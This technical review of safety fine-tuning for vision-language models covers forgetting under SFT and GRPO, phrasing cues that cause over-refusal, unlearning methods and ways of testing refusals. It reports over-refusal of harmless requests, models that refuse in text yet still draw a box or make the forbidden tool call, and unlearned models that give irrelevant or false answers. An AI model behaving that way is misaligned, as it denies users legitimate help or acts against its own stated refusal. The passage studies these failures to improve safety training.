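Rong and colleagues attribute SafeGRPO's stable general scores partly to reinforcement learning itself, which they say causes less forgetting than SFT. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) support this view in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual tasks in sequence, once with SFT and once with GRPO. By the end, accuracy on the tasks had fallen an average of 10.4 points from its peak with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO.

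In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the tasks in such experiments were too familiar to the models. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on five more recent tasks, including navigation and financial charts. SFT and GRPO taught the tasks about equally well, with scores immediately after training on each task averaging 62.8% for SFT and 59.3% for GRPO. This time, GRPO also caused considerable forgetting.

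| Experiment | Test | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| | MMLU-Pro (text only) | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 |
| | POPE | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 |
| Luo and colleagues | Average of 11 general scores | 59.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 |
| | POPE | 87.2 | 84.6 | 83.7 |

GRPO preserved more general ability than SFT in both experiments, but in the later one it lowered the POPE score slightly more than SFT did, so a developer can't assume that reinforcement learning protects against hallucination. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly found that reinforcement learning did better than SFT but still caused noticeable forgetting.

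Lai and colleagues' comparison of SFT and GRPO has a serious confound. They used a learning rate of 1e-5 for SFT and 1e-6 for GRPO, and the batch sizes also differed. The tenfold difference in learning rate could by itself explain much of the difference in forgetting. GRPO also learned less on some tasks. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, it finished at 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for SFT. Rong and colleagues' comparison has similar problems, because they used the same two learning rates and trained their supervised baselines on different data from SafeGRPO.

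A fairer test tries many settings for each method and compares models that learned the new task equally well. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) did this with a 3B text model, training dozens of versions on mathematics, science and tool use. The models trained with GRPO still forgot less than those trained with SFT. Under either method, the amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. In a small experiment with images of digits, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to what the model already predicted.

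These results suggest that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. In GRPO, the model learns from its own answers, which are already fairly likely, whereas SFT usually uses answers from another source. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple mathematical model that even correct examples can cause forgetting, because training also teaches their style. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that SFT on answers the model had written before training still caused substantial forgetting, but that generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced it considerably. The abilities tested included refusing harmful requests.

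The strongest challenge comes from Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026). *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* reran the text experiment in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting from SFT, using a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size. SFT then matched GRPO's gain on the new task with almost no loss of other abilities. In another experiment, on tool use, gentler settings preserved 9 points of general ability and lowered the score on the new task by about 1 point, or about one answer on the 97-question test. Each result is an average of three training runs.

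Joshi and colleagues' experiments are the best controlled here, and they show that SFT doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. They don't show that SFT always matches GRPO, because they compare the two directly on only one task and one text model. None of these experiments compares carefully tuned SFT and GRPO for safety training on a VLM.

Until someone runs that comparison, gentle SFT is worth trying first because it takes less compute. With eight outputs per prompt, one pass through SafeGRPO's 3,000 prompts requires generating about 24,000 outputs of up to 4,096 tokens each, while SFT needs only one written answer per prompt. Joshi and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the loss of general ability and then choosing the settings that give the largest gain within it. If no SFT run improves safety enough within that limit, GRPO is worth the extra compute, especially for a model whose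 reasoning also needs to be safe.

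## Checking that the model refuses for the right reasons

A model can refuse nearly every harmful request in a test without learning what makes a request harmful. Suppose every harmful question in the training set is about a person and every harmless one is about an object. The model can fit this data perfectly by refusing all questions about people. If the test questions follow the same pattern, it will score well on them too, and the fault will appear only when a user asks something harmless about a person. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation, and the feature the model relies on is a surface cue.

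### Phrasing as a cue in VLGuard

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a cue of this kind in VLGuard, where the way a question is phrased predicts whether the reference answer is a refusal. One common phrasing accounts for more than 80% of the questions the model should answer, and another appears only in questions it should refuse, although neither phrasing has anything to do with danger.

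In one study, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 4.5% of VLGuard's safe test questions after mixed fine-tuning on VLGuard, but 91.8% when the same questions were harmlessly reworded. The original LLaVA refused 0.4% with either wording, so the safety training caused the extra refusals. Rewording harmful questions also makes the model less likely to refuse them. The study's remedy reduces this effect but does not remove it.

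Other checks suggest that the wording triggers the refusals. Hiding the cue made the model less likely to refuse a safe question. Adding noise or blur to the pictures, or changing their colours, moved the refusal rates by less than one point.

Testing the model on questions from another dataset would have revealed much of the over-refusal, without rewording any questions. The same model refused 68.7% of SPA-VL's safe questions, up from 14.7% before training.

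### Machine unlearning as a remedy

Machine unlearning is further training that tries to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from a finished model. Chen, Yao and colleagues reasoned that a model can't learn to link a phrasing with refusal if the training data contain no refusals. They kept VLGuard's harmful questions, dropped the reference refusals and minimised

L = L_forget + γ L_retain

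L_forget covers the harmful examples, L_retain covers ordinary ones, and γ sets the balance between the two. The team tried two forms of L_forget, both from research on text models.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations. For a harmful example x, the loss is

L_forget = ‖M(x) − c · v‖²

- M(x) is the model's activations in a few early layers (layers 4 to 6 in this experiment).
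- v is a random vector, and c sets its scale.
- x is a harmful question joined to a harmful answer from the original model.

Training moves the activations for such examples towards a meaningless direction. Later layers then receive too little usable information about the request to build a helpful answer.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) resembles DPO with only the rejected half of each pair:

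L_forget = −(2/β) log σ( −β log [π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)] )

The symbols mean the same as in DPO. The team set β to 0.6, which gives a starting loss of 2.31. Once x is about 150 times less likely than at the start, the log-ratio is −5, the loss is 0.16 and the gradient is less than a tenth of its starting size. The shrinking gradient limits the damage to the rest of the model. In this experiment, x is the harmful question alone, so the loss doesn't target any particular answer.

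Unlearning often made the VLMs unstable or caused them to collapse when L_retain had only the usual retain terms for text models. The team added ordinary supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard's safe examples and LLaVA's original data to L_retain. The other part of L_retain keeps the model close to the original on these examples, by matching the original's activations (for RMU) or by discouraging a fall in the examples' probability (for NPO).

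These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent. VQAv2 is a test of questions about everyday photographs.

| Training | Harmful VLGuard requests answered | Safe questions refused, original wording | Safe questions refused, reworded | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 78.5 |
| Supervised (mixed) | 0.2 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 78.2 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 77.3 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 77.0 |

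Both unlearning methods removed most of the refusals that rewording had caused. They lowered the VQAv2 score by between one and two points, while supervised training lowered it by 0.3. The unlearned models were also slightly less safe than the supervised model on requests in their original wording. On FigStep, for example, the supervised model answered none of the harmful requests, while the RMU model answered 4% and the NPO model 6%.

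Using fewer harmful examples reduced the loss of accuracy. With a random tenth of them, the RMU model scored 78.3% on VQAv2 and refused only 2.0% of the reworded safe questions, but it answered 7.5% of VLGuard's harmful requests.

### Irrelevant answers instead of refusals

On VLGuard's harmful questions, the RMU model gave irrelevant answers about 94% of the time and refused less than 5%. The NPO model gave irrelevant answers 46% of the time and refused 51%. The supervised model refused almost every time.

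The judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was told to label an answer "irrelevant" if it changed the subject, but also if it was vague, badly written or nonsensical. It gave this label to 30% of LLaVA's replies before any unlearning. A vague but harmful answer would therefore count as safe, so the true rate of harmful answers may be higher than the rate in the table.

The over-refusal result has a related weakness, because Chen, Yao and colleagues counted only refusals and the RMU model hardly ever refuses. It refused a larger share of the reworded safe questions (7.6%) than of the harmful ones (4.8%). If it gave irrelevant answers to some safe questions, the over-refusal score would not count them. Its VQAv2 accuracy suggests that it still answers ordinary questions, but few of those resemble the harmful ones.

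Irrelevant answers deny help to someone who is planning harm, which is the main purpose of safety training, but they don't warn someone who asks about a dangerous mixture without knowing it's dangerous. Users also can't tell whether the model declined, misread the picture or broke down. An irrelevant answer may also describe things that aren't in the picture, in which case training against harm has added hallucinations.

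Research on text models supports this last concern. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models about facts that unlearning should have removed. Methods that only suppress knowledge, including NPO, made models produce gibberish or damaging false claims about real people, which the paper calls unacceptable on ethical and legal grounds. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) divides honesty after unlearning into two parts: whether a model recognises what it no longer knows, and whether it says so. Existing methods failed on at least one.

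VLMs show the same problem. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, trained models to forget facts about fictitious people. A judge model scored how well each reply acknowledged that the information was unavailable, and the best models in the paper scored 5. With Qwen3-VL-8B, NPO scored 0.14. The team's own method scored 4.42 by combining three kinds of training:

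- It lowers the probability of the words that state the fact, leaving the rest of the sentence alone.
- It trains the model to match a frozen copy of itself whose prompt says the information is unavailable.
- It trains the model to keep answering questions about other people.

Removing the training on how to reply lowered the score to 1.09, and removing the training on other people made the model refuse every question about them. Admitting ignorance of a fact differs from declining a dangerous request, but a similar combination might make unlearning more suitable for safety training.

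Unlearning can also create surface cues. *Position* (2024) describes a test in which researchers replaced one wrong option in ordinary multiple-choice questions with a phrase from a topic that an RMU model had unlearned. The model's accuracy fell almost to chance. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that phrases more typical of the unlearned documents harmed performance more.

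Peleg and colleagues found both kinds of failure in a text model trained with RMU to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The model responded to a harmless question about the letters in the word "Challenger" with repeated fragments. It also retained the facts it was meant to forget, revealing only 4% of them when asked directly but all of them when the question supplied the detail and asked for the event. RMU's resistance to rewording in the VLGuard experiment may therefore not extend to other kinds of rewording.

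For a public assistant, a short explanation is much better than an irrelevant answer. *Safety Mirage* makes a stronger case that training on reference refusals teaches models to rely on the cue than that RMU should replace this training. Its experiments cover only LLaVA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also omit an obvious comparison with supervised training on VLGuard using questions reworded so that phrasing no longer predicts the answer.

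### Removing the cue from the training data

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy of this kind on text models. GPT-4o removed the harmful part of each harmful training question and kept the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to retrieve documents from it legally. After training on harmful questions alone, a version of Llama 3 with little earlier safety training refused all of these harmless requests, up from 3.6% before.

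The team then paired harmless versions with normal answers and replaced about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca with 248 of these pairs. The results for the same model, in percent, were as follows.

| Test | No training | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics questions refused (GSM-8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless but alarming questions refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
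| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, though the model answered more harmful requests. The baseline was unusually bad because it refused nearly every mathematics question. The gain would probably be smaller where general data already work well, as they did in Zong and colleagues' experiments with VLGuard. Still, 248 examples take little work to produce, and they cover the exact wording that the model would otherwise learn from the harmful questions to treat as a cue for refusal.

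The position of the refusal in the reference answer matters too. Kim and Kim moved the stock refusal sentence from the beginning of each safe answer to the end. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 60% of XSTest's safe questions instead of 39%, while its answers to harmful requests hardly changed. This may be because, when a model is trained to open with an apology, its first words determine whether it refuses, before it has written anything about the request.

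### Refusing in text but not in boxes

A model's refusals can also depend on the form of answer the user requests. Many VLMs can mark an object with a point or a box, giving coordinates that a program or robot can then act on. Shayegani and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests to test this. Both requests in a pair use the same picture and question, but one asks for text and the other for a point or box. One pair asks which object would injure a bystander if it rolled off a conveyor belt. The untrained model refused the text request but drew a box when asked for one.

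The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Qwen3-VL-8B refused before and after the team's training.

| Type of harm | Text, before | Box, before | Box, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm (VLSU) | 78.0 | 9.7 | 96.5 |
| Social stereotypes (BBQ-V) | 88.8 | 15.0 | 92.8 |
| Robot safety (Asimov-2.0) | 45.7 | 4.9 | 68.9 |

All five models in the study, including two commercial ones from 2026, refused less often when asked for coordinates than when asked for text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest gap, refusing 93.6% of the VLSU requests when asked for text and 74.1% when asked for points. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning, which supported refusal for 64.5% of the stereotype requests, but it marked a target in more than 99% of them.

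Safety instructions in the prompt did not solve the problem. The most effective instruction for Qwen3-VL raised the model's refusal rate on the VLSU box requests from 9.7% to 39.5%, but it also caused the model to refuse 43.7% of harmless text questions from the same source, up from none.

Language models that use software tools have a similar weakness. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six models and found that each sometimes refused in text but still made the forbidden tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that tool behaviour did not match the refusal for up to 66% of the requests a model had refused in chat. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found evidence that training on text refusals can carry over to tool use for three combinations of model and training recipe, but each result came from a single run, and the same recipe did not work reliably on other models.

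### What each part of the training mix does

Shayegani and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B's language model on 3,068 examples and kept the image encoder and projector frozen. The three parts of the mix, described earlier, had these sizes:

- 120 harmful requests with refusals, of which 100 asked for a box and 20 for text.
- 1,400 harmless look-alikes, of which 400 asked for a box and 1,000 for text.
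- 1,548 ordinary tasks of locating objects.

Refusals made up only 4% of the mix but raised the refusal rate on VLSU's harmful box requests to 96.5%. The score on PointArena, a 982-question test of ordinary pointing, went from 65.5% to 65.4%. If about 10% of the answers changed, a true loss of 2 points is still possible, but a large loss is not.

The team then removed parts of the mix and retrained from the original model. All figures are percentages.

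| Training data | Harmful box requests refused (VLSU) | Harmless box requests refused (BBQ-V) | MOSSBench refusals | PointArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7 | 0.3 | 15.3 | 65.5 |
| Full mix | 96.5 | 1.3 | 24.7 | 65.4 |
| No harmless look-alikes | 99.8 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 65.1 |
| No ordinary location tasks | 96.1 | 1.3 | 26.3 | 66.7 |
| No harmless examples with boxes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 | 6.7 |
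| No refusals or look-alikes with boxes | 1.8 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 65.9 |
| No refusals or look-alikes in text | 94.2 | 2.3 | 55.0 | 68.2 |

The model trained without harmless look-alikes would pass a careless evaluation, because it refused almost every harmful request and pointed as well as before. But it also refused every harmless box request in the BBQ-V control set.

In two other rows, the form of the request acted as a cue, much as phrasing did in VLGuard. When the training data had no harmless box examples, every box request in it was paired with a refusal, and the trained model almost stopped drawing boxes. When the data had no box refusals, every box request was paired with a box, and the model refused fewer harmful box requests than before training. This second dataset had only 20 refusals, all in text, but they still raised refusal of VLSU's text requests from 78.0% to 86.5%. A shortage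 of refusals therefore doesn't fully explain why the training failed to carry over to boxes.

Removing the ordinary location tasks alone did no harm. Pointing ability collapsed only when Shayegani and colleagues also removed the look-alikes with boxes, although they present both harmless parts of the mix as necessary. A developer needs some harmless examples in each output form, but they don't have to come from a separate dataset.

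The rise in MOSSBench refusals suggests that the full mix still taught the model some general caution. The model also refused more of the harmful counterparts to MOSSBench's harmless requests, up from 73.8% to 85.2%. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew only from 58.5 to 60.5 points, so on this test it became more cautious but hardly better at telling the two apart. On the VLSU box requests, by contrast, it refused 96.5% of the harmful ones and only 3.7% of the harmless ones.

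Refusals on the robot-safety test rose from 4.9% to 68.9%, although training included no robot-safety examples, which shows that refusal spread to a new kind of harm. This result is harder to interpret because the test has no harmless requests, so some of the rise could be general caution. The trained model refused 97% of box requests that would harm a person, but 59% of those that would harm the robot and 64% of those that would damage property.

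A text refusal can cause problems for a program that expects coordinates. The team also trained a version that keeps the usual output format, with the refusal in the label and a fixed placeholder box. It refused 98.6% of VLSU's harmful box requests, but its training mix had 300 refusals instead of 120. Any program that uses this output has to recognise the placeholder, or it may treat the box as a real location.

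### A procedure for testing refusals

A developer can run the following checks on both the original and the trained model.

1. **Reword harmless questions.** Take about 200 harmless questions on sensitive subjects and write each in several ways, for example as a question, a polite request and an instruction. Have someone confirm that the meaning is unchanged, then compare the answers question by question. Suppose one rewording turns 14 answers into refusals and 4 refusals into answers. Refusals have then risen by 5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9. Count irrelevant answers as well as refusals, since a model that has undergone unlearning may fail in that way.

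2. **Test unseen kinds of harm.** Leave at least one kind of harm out of training, along with the image collection and question writer that supplied it. Include harmless requests on the same subject, so that general caution doesn't pass for an understanding of the new harm.

3. **Request other forms of output.** Put each harmful request to the model in every form the product supports, such as text, boxes, structured data and tool calls. Judge the coordinates or the action itself, even if the accompanying text contains a refusal. Run tool calls in a simulated environment where they can't do damage, and repeat the test with harmless requests in the same forms.

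4. **Use matched safe and unsafe pairs.** Some pairs should keep the question and change the picture. "How should I mix these two?" is harmless with a photo of flour and milk, but not with a photo of two cleaning products that react. Other pairs should keep the picture and change the request, with phrasing and length as similar as possible. VLGuard already pairs safe and unsafe questions about the same photo, but a model can often separate them by phrasing alone. Count a pair as correct only if the model helps with the safe request and withholds help from the unsafe one. A model that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that relies only on a cue that both requests share.

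## Checking what the training cost: general ability, truthfulness and lasting safety

Two studies of fine-tuning on the VLGuard dataset reported conflicting results for general ability. In 2024, Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B on it, and the model's general scores stayed about level. In 2025, Rong and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard as a baseline for SafeGRPO, and the model's average on five general tests fell from 78.0 to 16.9. The model also refused 95% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, up from 21%.

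### Why Qwen3-VL collapsed and LLaVA did not

Rong and colleagues also trained both sizes of the model on Think-in-Safety, a dataset whose safe answers include written reasoning. All numbers in the table are percentages. IconQA has questions about simple diagrams.

| Test | 8B, original | 8B, VLGuard | 8B, Think-in-Safety | 4B, original | 4B, VLGuard | 4B, Think-in-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
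| ScienceQA | 91.9 | 5.6 | 39.5 | 85.9 | 7.2 | 76.1 |
| IconQA | 87.7 | 9.0 | 49.5 | 83.6 | 13.3 | 78.2 |
| MathVista | 60.0 | 20.1 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 18.5 | 53.0 |
| MM-Vet | 62.9 | 30.9 | 49.0 | 63.4 | 27.2 | 52.2 |
| POPE | 87.4 | 19.2 | 63.2 | 87.7 | 16.6 | 34.2 |
| Harmless requests refused (MOSSBench) | 21.0 | 95.0 | 64.0 | 27.0 | 98.3 | 68.7 |

The safety gain was small by comparison. VLGuard raised the 8B model's average on three jailbreak tests from 89.3 to 97.0. ECSO converts the image into text when the model answers, without any training. It raised the jailbreak average to 95.7 and left the general average at 78.0.

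The two VLGuard experiments differed in several ways.

| | Zong and colleagues | Rong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
| Usual output | A direct answer | Reasoning, then an answer in a set format |
| Weights trained | Whole language model, or LoRA | Whole language model |
| Ordinary data | 5,000 examples | None mentioned |
| Learning rate, full fine-tuning | 1e-5 | 1e-5 |
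| Batch size | 128 | 8 |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 |

Full fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Zong and colleagues used it too, at the same learning rate. A lack of ordinary data could explain much of the over-refusal, since LLaVA also refused most of XSTest's harmless questions after training on VLGuard alone. It explains the drop in general scores less well, because LLaVA's average did not fall in that experiment. In the MultiTrust-X experiments described earlier, training on VLGuard alone lowered LLaVA's reasoning score by about 10 points, not 60.

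The number of updates may matter more. Three passes through VLGuard's roughly 3,000 pairs at a batch size of 8 take about 1,100 updates, compared with about 190 in Zong and colleagues' run. With an optimiser like Adam, the size of each update depends mainly on the learning rate, so six times as many updates can move the weights much further. However, if the batch size was 8 on each of the four GPUs, the three passes took only about 280 updates.

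Rong and colleagues blame the answer format and overfitting to the safety data. The scoring programs expect the final answer inside a particular formatting command, and the trained model stopped using it. VLGuard's reference answers are plain prose of roughly 40 to 90 words, with no reasoning before them. LLaVA already answered this way, but a reasoning model has to abandon its usual format to imitate these answers.

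Shayegani and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. They also applied supervised fine-tuning to a reasoning model, VisionReasoner-7B, but took the answers to harmless look-alikes from the model itself, so those answers kept its format. Its score for ordinary pointing rose from 62.4% to 64.1%, and its refusals on MOSSBench rose from 2.3% to 13.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B, trained the same way, also kept its pointing score, and no subskill moved by more than 3.5 points. Pointing was the only general ability they tested, so the models may have lost others. Still, these results show that supervised fine-tuning does not have to break a recent VLM or a reasoning model.

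The evidence that LLaVA kept its abilities is also weaker than its steady average scores suggest. Zong and colleagues had three people compare answers to harmless questions without knowing which model wrote them. The 7B model's new answers won 55% of the time after post-hoc training and 50% after mixed training. For the 13B model, the figures were 52% and 42%. With only 30 questions per comparison, the standard error is about 9 points, so even the 42% is compatible with no change.

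Repeating Rong and colleagues' training run with one change at a time would test the explanations directly: first fewer updates, then added ordinary data, then reference answers rewritten in the model's own format. Until someone does this, a developer should not expect VLGuard's results on LLaVA to carry over to a reasoning model.

### Finding the cause of a fall

A benchmark score can fall because the model lost a skill, because it refuses the questions, or because the scoring program can't find its answers. The trained 8B model scored 19.2% on POPE, which uses yes/no questions. A model that could no longer use the image but still answered would score about 50%, so the low score strongly suggests that the model refused questions or that the scoring program couldn't find its answers.

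The accuracy of 19.2% is the share of responses in which the program found an answer, multiplied by the share of those answers that were right. If the model was only guessing, half of those answers were right, so the program found an answer in 38% of responses (0.192 / 0.5). If the model was as accurate as before, 87.4% were right, and the program found an answer in 22% of responses (0.192 / 0.874). Either way, the program found no usable answer in more than 60% of responses, unless the model systematically gave the wrong answer, which is hard to believe.

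This calculation assumes the score is accuracy, as Rong and colleagues state. POPE's usual main score is F1, and a model that answered "No" to nearly everything could have an F1 of 19% with an accuracy above 50%. The ScienceQA result supports the same conclusion without this ambiguity, since 5.6% is far below the score expected from random guessing on multiple-choice questions.

Formatting probably doesn't explain the whole drop. MM-Vet uses a judge model that reads the full answer, so a missing formatting command should matter less there, yet the 8B model still lost about half its original score. Refusals, missing reasoning or lost skill must explain that loss. In Think-in-Safety's results, the 4B model kept most of its ScienceQA score and lost most of its POPE score, while the 8B model did the reverse. A general loss of vision is unlikely to produce opposite patterns in two models of the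 same family. Rong and colleagues don't report how many responses were refusals or had no readable answer, so the published figures aren't enough to separate the causes.

Suppose a model answers 870 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly before training and 190 afterwards. A developer who has the saved responses can sort the new ones and then mark them by their content.

| Type of response | Number | Right, according to the program | Right by content |
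|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the expected form | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Answer in another form | 500 | 0 | 430 |
| Refusal | 280 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 190 | 620 |

The score fell by 68 points, 43 of them because of the format. The other 25 points represent a loss of 250 questions. If the original model had answered 244 of the refused questions correctly, refusals account for nearly all of that loss, and lost skill accounts for less than a point.

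The sorting needs some care:

- **Parse failures.** Count the responses in which the program finds no answer, for both models. Count those that reached the length limit separately, because a reasoning model may simply have run out of room before its final answer.
- **Refusals.** Count refusals on the general tests as well as on the safety tests. Accuracy on the remaining questions can mislead if the model refuses the harder ones, so compare it with the original model's accuracy on those same questions.
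- **Rescoring by content.** A person or judge model should mark both models' responses without knowing which model wrote them. A response should count as right only if it commits to one answer, or a generous judge will turn vague replies into correct ones.

It also helps to repeat the test with a prompt that states the required format clearly. If the score recovers, the model can still use the format but no longer does so by default.

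A format loss still matters if a program has to read the answers. The remedy is to add ordinary training examples in the required format. For over-refusal, the remedy is to add more harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and for lost skill, it is to use a lower learning rate or fewer updates.

### Eight methods on one model

The MultiTrust-X comparison by Zhang and colleagues gives a wider view of the trade-offs, testing eight remedies on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The overall score is the average of ten scores out of 100, four of which are shown in the table. "Perception and reasoning" and "misleading input" are the two truthfulness scores.

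| Method | Overall | Perception and reasoning | Misleading input | Resisting jailbreaks | Protecting private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 54.1 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 26.8 |
| RLAIF-7B (trained against hallucination) | 55.4 | 50.4 | 38.4 | 56.4 | 64.8 |
| VCD (changes how the model picks words) | 45.5 | 52.6 | 39.8 | 28.5 | 26.8 |
| FARECLIP (attack-resistant image encoder) | 50.2 | 45.6 | 35.3 | 45.4 | 27.5 |
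| SimCLIP (attack-resistant image encoder) | 50.1 | 45.3 | 36.6 | 34.6 | 29.7 |
| VLGuard (refusal training) | 67.4 | 48.0 | 38.8 | 97.6 | 75.2 |
| SPA-VL (preference training for safety) | 66.0 | 48.1 | 40.3 | 91.8 | 99.3 |
| ECSO (safety check at answering time) | 50.9 | 51.9 | 38.4 | 59.2 | 34.8 |
| ETA (safety check at answering time) | 55.5 | 51.1 | 39.0 | 74.1 | 58.9 |

VLGuard produced the highest overall score but lowered both truthfulness scores. Six of the ten scores concern safety, fairness or privacy, where the right response is often a refusal. Three of these six (jailbreaks, private data and bias) account for about 15 points of VLGuard's 19-point overall gain. An average like this can therefore rise while the model becomes less useful, so developers should check the truthfulness scores separately.

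Every method in the table, including the two meant to reduce hallucination, lowered both truthfulness scores. RLAIF-7B did improve on basic perception, from 66.9 to 74.6, so it must have lost more on the other tasks in that column, which cover harder reasoning and factual questions. The two replacement encoders did worst on both scores. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss on perception tasks to these encoders passing less visual detail to the language model.

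However, the column for misleading input looks suspicious. ECSO doesn't change the model's weights, and in Rong and colleagues' tests it left three of Qwen3-VL-8B's five general scores unchanged. Here it apparently lowered LLaVA's score by 10 points, about as much as VLGuard did. Yet Zhang and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that ECSO raised LLaVA's score on deceptive pictures, one of the three tasks in this column, from 60.0 to 61.2. They also say their comparison of methods covers a subset of the benchmark's tasks. If the original model's score came from the full set, the first row is not comparable with the others. The losses in perception and reasoning are more believable. The score there fell 6 points with VLGuard and 2 with ECSO, and reasoning also declined in the separate experiments on VLGuard's data mix.

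The paper's text also contradicts its table on whether training against hallucination improves safety. Zhang and colleagues write that resistance to harmful content "shows no significant enhancement" with the two hallucination methods. That fits VCD but not RLAIF-7B, whose jailbreak score rose by 19 points and whose score for protecting private data more than doubled. The paper doesn't explain these gains. A model that has learned to claim less about an image may also be more likely to decline a request, but this comparison didn't test that.

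### Do truthfulness and refusal conflict inside the model?

Some researchers think that training for truthfulness can weaken refusal because the two behaviours share parts of the network. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues tested this idea on text-only models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025). They applied two existing methods that make a model more truthful by adjusting its internal activations. Both raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, but also made the model answer more harmful requests.

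They then looked for a single direction that controls hallucination. They trained a rank-1 adapter on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. Such an adapter can move a layer's output along only one line. Moving the output the opposite way along that line should make the model more truthful. The table gives the results in percent.

| Strength of the push away from hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy | AdvBench requests answered unsafely | StrongReject requests answered unsafely |
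|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

To find out which parts of the network were responsible, they switched off one attention head at a time. (Each attention layer has many heads, which work in parallel.) For each head they computed

C = (fall in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (fall in log-probability of the right answer)

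If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, C is 0.4, and the head was supporting the wrong answer. The researchers repeated the procedure with refusals and harmful answers to find the heads that support refusal. Some heads supported both wrong answers and refusal. When the researchers patched the 20 most important of these shared heads and strengthened heads that do not support refusal, the model answered far more harmful requests.

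The overlap is evidence for a shared mechanism, but the steering results could also arise because steering makes the model more willing to answer anything, which would raise some accuracy scores and weaken refusal. One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. A user asks a loaded question about race and crime, and the original model declines. The reply labelled as truthful lists crime rates for six groups, but the model probably made them up, because the whole-number part of all six figures ends in 44. Steering the model equally hard in an unrelated direction would help show how much of the lost safety is specific to truthfulness.

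Mahmoud and colleagues' remedy protects refusal during later fine-tuning. They pass the activations of the shared heads through a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits them into many separate features of which only a few are active at once. They keep the features linked to refusal and discard those also linked to hallucination. At each training step, they remove the part of the gradient g that lies in the space S spanned by these refusal features:

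g′ = g − Π_S(g)

Here Π_S(g) is the projection of g onto S. In two dimensions, if the gradient is (3, 4) and refusal lies along the second axis, the projection is (0, 4) and training uses the remainder, (3, 0). The model can still learn from the data, but not by changing the refusal features.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless commonsense questions, then repeated the training with 10% harmful examples added. "Task average" is the average accuracy on seven tasks, and "unsafe" is the share of AdvBench requests the model answered unsafely. Both are percentages.

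| Training | Task average, harmless data | Unsafe, harmless data | Task average, 10% harmful | Unsafe, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 0.8 | | |
| Ordinary SFT | 68.7 | 9.2 | 69.3 | 86.0 |
| LoRA | 76.4 | 2.9 | 75.4 | 55.2 |
| With refusal features protected | 75.1 | 0.6 | 73.6 | 4.0 |

The paper reports that ordinary SFT averages 56.2% on the tasks when trained on harmless data, and claims that its method gains about 19 points over that. But SFT's seven scores in the paper's table average 68.7%, so the gain is about 6 points. The method is slightly worse than LoRA on the tasks, and its main benefit is safety when the data contain harmful examples. The method also used 200 harmful prompts, which the plain LoRA run did not have, to find the refusal features. A simpler remedy, which would make a useful comparison, is to pair the same prompts with ordinary refusals and add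 them to the training data.

Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the mechanism or the remedy on VLMs. The falsehoods in TruthfulQA are also quite different from invented objects, such as a microwave that isn't in the picture. Invented objects can have visual causes, so the attention heads involved are not necessarily the ones that support refusal.

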